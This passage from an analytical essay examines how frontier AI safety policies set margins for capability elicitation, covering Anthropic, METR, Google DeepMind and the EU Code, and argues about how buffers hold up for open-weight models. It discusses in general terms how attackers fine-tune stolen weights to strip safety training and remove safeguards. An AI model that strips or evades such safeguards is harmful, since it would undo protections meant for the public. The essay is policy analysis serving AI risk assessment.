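| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold increase in compute, or three months | Sixfold buffer |
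| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | No number; testers match realistic attackers and make informal forecasts |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Risk report every three to six months, and extra analyses for significantly more capable models | No number; the company argues its case in the report |

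Under the first policy, Anthropic tested whether models had passed "yellow lines", which were meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. For Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its teams informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of elicitation, with no further pretraining, would take the model past the yellow line for autonomous replication. They also estimated a 30% chance of passing at least one yellow line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cybersecurity. The chance of a dangerous model was much lower than 30%, because the sixfold buffer still separated the yellow lines from real danger. But the estimates show that the company expected a few months of elicitation to matter, even if no one trained a larger model.

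The early method also required evaluators to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be 21,000 of its 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $42,000 at $2 an hour. OpenAI assumed that an attacker could spend at least $1 million. A percentage rule requires the least spending on the cheapest models, even though attackers may have just as much money to spend on those.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's exact size. Anthropic replaced the numbers with general requirements to match the efforts expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how scaling and research would change the results. It also lengthened the testing interval from three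 months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

That second change requires a larger buffer. If elicitation methods improve at a steady rate, doubling the interval squares the factor the buffer has to cover. Methods that improve a model by a factor of 1.5 in three months improve it by a factor of 2.25 in six. Better tests could still justify the longer interval, since a test that misses less to begin with needs a smaller buffer.

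By version 2.2, the elicitation requirement required researchers to show that, with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights, and test a version of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider better agent software, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

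In version 2.2, Anthropic planned for attackers with limited resources. It aimed to rule out dangerous results unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. It said it included headroom in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or stole it in the months after testing. It did not say how much, and described such effects as very difficult to estimate.

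Anthropic kept a calendar trigger alongside the fourfold one, counting gains from fine-tuning and elicitation in months, because it had no metric that could combine them with gains from pretraining. The lack of such a metric also weakened the sixfold buffer, whose unit described bigger or better-trained models. Much of what an attacker could do to stolen weights had no agreed value in that unit. Compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to assign such values.

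Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. The company said it could not specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It moved to regular risk reports, in which it argues from the available evidence that the risks are acceptable. The four updates through July 2026 did not bring back a numerical buffer.

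Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" as a numerical multiple, so outsiders can no longer calculate when a new analysis is due. The fixed schedule of three to six months limits the delay, but only for models that the company can still control.

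Version 3.4 does, however, describe the attacker more concretely. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it describes a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The budget is close to what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, but this team also has subject expertise. An assessor can try to match such a team in a test, whereas it was unclear what kind of attacker a sixfold buffer was supposed to represent.

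### METR's adjustment and its one-hour limit

METR's 2024 protocol for risks from autonomous AI systems instead adjusts the score before comparing it with a threshold. The evaluator measures the model's time horizon, estimates what it would become after further scaling or a stated number of months of elicitation, and uses the higher figure. This adjustment is the M in C(E) + M < T.

METR bases the size of the adjustment on what the developer plans to do. Separate thresholds could apply to keeping the weights, using the model internally, selling access to it and training an improved version. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer would have to allow for the additional fine-tuning that others might do.

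A small improvement can matter a lot on METR's scale. In the invented example of a model with a 42-minute horizon, raising the success rate by 25 percentage points on just one group of tasks would lengthen the horizon to one hour. An assessor who expected six months of elicitation to produce that gain should already treat the model as having a one-hour horizon.

METR offered its one-hour limit because it had no general rule that it felt able to defend for turning scores into precautions. It judged that a model below the limit was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk, even after a further fourfold scale-up. METR had set the limit low enough to allow for that scale-up, so the evaluator did not have to add anything to the measured score.

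The 0.1% came from an example in which a developer accepts less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, and therefore a much smaller chance for each of the next few scale-ups. The limit rested on judgement because METR had not measured how the horizon grows with effective compute, though it listed that among the experiments it would like to see.

The one-hour limit is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's much longer time horizon did not concern METR in 2025. A limit set low enough to be safe under great uncertainty will eventually stop models that turn out to be harmless. METR expected this and suggested that developers who cross an early limit should usually pause and build better tests. A developer deciding whether to publish weights can easily pause, since it loses only time.

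### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company compares test results with "alert thresholds" set significantly below these levels, and calls the difference a safety buffer.

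Google chose the alert thresholds so that if a frontier model stays below one, models are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular test. It also runs extra tests when it sees or expects exceptional progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level.

Unlike the sixfold figure, this buffer has a clear purpose, which is to cover at least the progress expected between two tests. But in the report's account of the buffer, Google did not give its size or the probability it means by "unlikely". Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether an alert threshold is 5 points below the critical level or 30.

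In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. They gave Google DeepMind 10% for how often it evaluates its models, because its framework relies on a "safety buffer" that it doesn't describe. They gave it 25% for how it accounts for improvements made after training. On their scale, 10% means that a company barely acknowledges the subject, and 25% means that it addresses the subject partially, with little information.

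The rating covers only what companies promise in their policies, so the explanation in the Gemini report could not have improved Google's score. Google might have a careful internal method for setting its buffer, but the criticism is that outsiders have to take that on trust and would not notice if the buffer shrank. A low score therefore does not show that the buffer is too small.

Company policies often lack detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the same 12 companies covered the timing of evaluations, but only seven covered how to bring out a model's full capabilities. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no such policy when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, and so had published no safety margin. Both are among the best-known publishers of open-weight models, which are the easiest for attackers to modify.

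### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code must define risk levels, mostly by what a model can do, and apply a safety margin when deciding whether a model is acceptable. The full English text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

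The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, and the developer must take three kinds of uncertainty into account when setting it:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as failing to bring out the model's full ability, or the poor historical accuracy of similar assessments
- doubts about the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

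The Code does not require the margin to be a number. A developer could state it in points, as a multiple of compute, as months of elicitation, or in words. But the developer must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be that someone develops a much better fine-tuning method.

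The reference to historical accuracy means that developers should widen the margin if similar assessments have proved too optimistic. This is a good idea, but developers can't yet do much with it for worst-case fine-tuning, because nobody appears to have checked the obvious example to learn from, OpenAI's forecast for gpt-oss.

The rules on elicitation are firmer. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning where suitable, and at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This is close to the "realistic attackers" standard in Anthropic's version 2.2. A stronger test reduces the margin a developer needs, but the developer still has to decide which attackers are relevant.

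The Code's one number related to effort is at least 20 business days, which it gives as an appropriate period for most evaluations. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 were both shorter. The Code also calls for enough staff, computing and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account, which in practice should mean a wider margin.

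A model can qualify for a shortcut if it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It must score no higher than this reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for errors in the comparison. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 looks much like this. But the new model must also introduce no new kind of risk scenario and have no known difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Publishing weights lets anyone remove the safeguards, so an open model would rarely qualify by comparison with a closed one.

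These rules apply to only some developers. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act without following the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the planned start of enforcement. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

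The AI Act presumes that a model falls under its strictest rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which at 400 trillion operations a second per chip comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. This rough estimate suggests that the Act would not automatically apply those rules to a model like gpt-oss, the one open-weight model with a detailed published worst-case study.

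### Testing the numbers

An enhancement found after the test might improve a model as much as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed produced larger gains than that. Dividing the buffer by the enhancement's gain gives the remaining buffer. If the result is below 1, a model tested at the very edge of the original buffer has now passed the threshold.

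| Improvement after the test | Total gain | Left of a fourfold buffer | Left of a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhancement worth 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning training, at Epoch AI's central estimate | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two enhancements worth 5, partly overlapping | 11.2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Two enhancements worth 5, combining fully | 25 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

So a single ordinary enhancement exceeds a fourfold buffer and uses up nearly all of a sixfold one. The factor of four was Anthropic's testing interval and the scale-up that METR's one-hour limit covered, but neither organisation proposed it as a buffer for open weights. If two such enhancements combined fully, the model would pass the threshold by a factor of more than four.

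The gains from the two methods may not combine fully. For example, a model that has learned to reason at length gains little from a prompt telling it to reason step by step. In the partly overlapping case, the second method adds half its usual gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.2 instead of 5. The combined gain is then about elevenfold, which still exceeds a sixfold buffer. The buffer would be large enough only if the second method added no more than a factor of 1.2.

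Enhancements can also help each other. A search engine is of little use to a model that can't plan what to look for, so training the model to plan might make the search engine more valuable. Multiplying the separate gains is therefore a convenient guess, and the true total could be higher or lower.

The gains may be smaller than fivefold, as Davidson and colleagues found when they rechecked step-by-step prompting with newer models. Two independent twofold gains multiply to a fourfold gain, which a sixfold buffer would cover. A technique that improves a model's mathematics may also not improve its advice on growing a virus.

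The buffer should only have to cover improvements that the evaluators did not use. If they tested gpt-oss with reasoning, browsing and good agent software, the measured score already includes most of the gains from them. A sixfold buffer that is adequate after a thorough test can therefore be far too small after a careless one. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's decision to replace its fixed number with a standard for the evaluators' effort.

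A single discovery can quickly exceed a buffer, as reasoning training may have done. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training was tenfold, compared with Anthropic's sixfold buffer, but its range was wide enough that the true gain could have been smaller than the buffer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, about a month before Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's changelog doesn't mention reasoning models.

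### Why a testing interval doesn't protect downloaded weights

The buffers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to last only until the next test, when the company could still restrict a closed model, whereas a buffer for published weights has to last as long as attackers might use those weights.

The difference is easy to see with an invented rate of progress. Suppose that new elicitation methods improve a fixed set of weights by a factor of g each year. After t years, the buffer has to be at least

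B = gᵗ.

If g is 3, a company that retests every six months needs a buffer of about 1.7. To cover three years of attacks on published weights, it would need a buffer of 27. A sixfold buffer would last about 20 months. If g is 1.5 a year, the company would need a buffer of only 1.2 for six months and about 3.4 for three years, and a sixfold buffer would last more than four years.

Nobody has measured g well enough to choose between these cases. It is probably lower for a fixed model than for the field, because attackers have to work with the pretraining they are given. Anthropic illustrates one of its thresholds with an example in which effective scale grows ninefold a year, from three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithms. An attacker with old weights doesn't get the larger pretraining run or most of the improvements in pretraining methods. The gains should also slow as the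 easy ones run out, and attackers will lose interest once better open models exist.

However, the formula leaves out improved versions of the model that other people publish, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. No fixed interval covers these versions, because they depend on what other people decide to do.

Publishing weights also removes the protection that filters and monitoring provide. If those safeguards work, a company can accept a closed model that is above a capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 of its policy that its tests of those safeguards might be impossible to pass if it released the weights, because fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the capability margin.

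### One multiple or several

Publishing a single multiple lets a company commit to a buffer before seeing any results, lets employees tell when they have to stop, and lets outsiders notice if the number changes. When Anthropic removed its "sixfold" figure, anyone could see the change in the changelog. If Google had made a similar change to its undisclosed buffer, probably nobody outside would know. Stelling and colleagues make a related argument for explicit limits on risk, which give outsiders a baseline for measuring later changes.

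A fixed multiple is also harder to negotiate down inside a company as a release date approaches, even if nobody can prove that it is the right size. If a policy requires only an "appropriate" margin, people who want to launch can always argue that this particular model needs a smaller one.

A single multiple can be too small for one danger and needlessly large for another. Reasoning training, for example, probably helps more with hacking than with laboratory troubleshooting. An assessor who applied the same multiple to every danger would ignore some of the best available evidence on where attackers can gain most.

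*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), for example, sets requirements that vary with how a developer deploys a model. It multiplies the model's effective compute by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1, and sets larger safety buffers for higher totals. A model with 100 units of effective compute has a total of 10 in a restricted service with an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.2. If the developer publishes the weights, users can attach any tools and run the model anywhere, so a cautious assessor would set both scores to 1, which raises the same model's total to 100.

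The proposal concerns harm from misaligned models, so an assessor can't apply its formula unchanged to malicious fine-tuning. It also scores a model relative to the current frontier, so an old open-weight model's score could fall as newer systems become more capable, even while attackers were improving the old model. It relies on a coordinator to rescore a model when its reach changes, which is hard when nobody knows who is running the model. Its idea that releasing weights should automatically raise the required buffer is still useful, because nobody would have to persuade the developer each time.

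Varying the margin by domain and release type leaves more room for mistakes and special pleading, because someone has to justify every number. A developer can limit both by fixing the numbers before testing and publishing its reasons. It can also keep a single multiple for deciding when to retest a model, which is the decision it suits best. To decide whether to publish weights, the developer needs to know how long the margin has to last and which improvements it has to cover. Neither Anthropic's sixfold buffer nor the EU's "appropriate" margin specifies these things.
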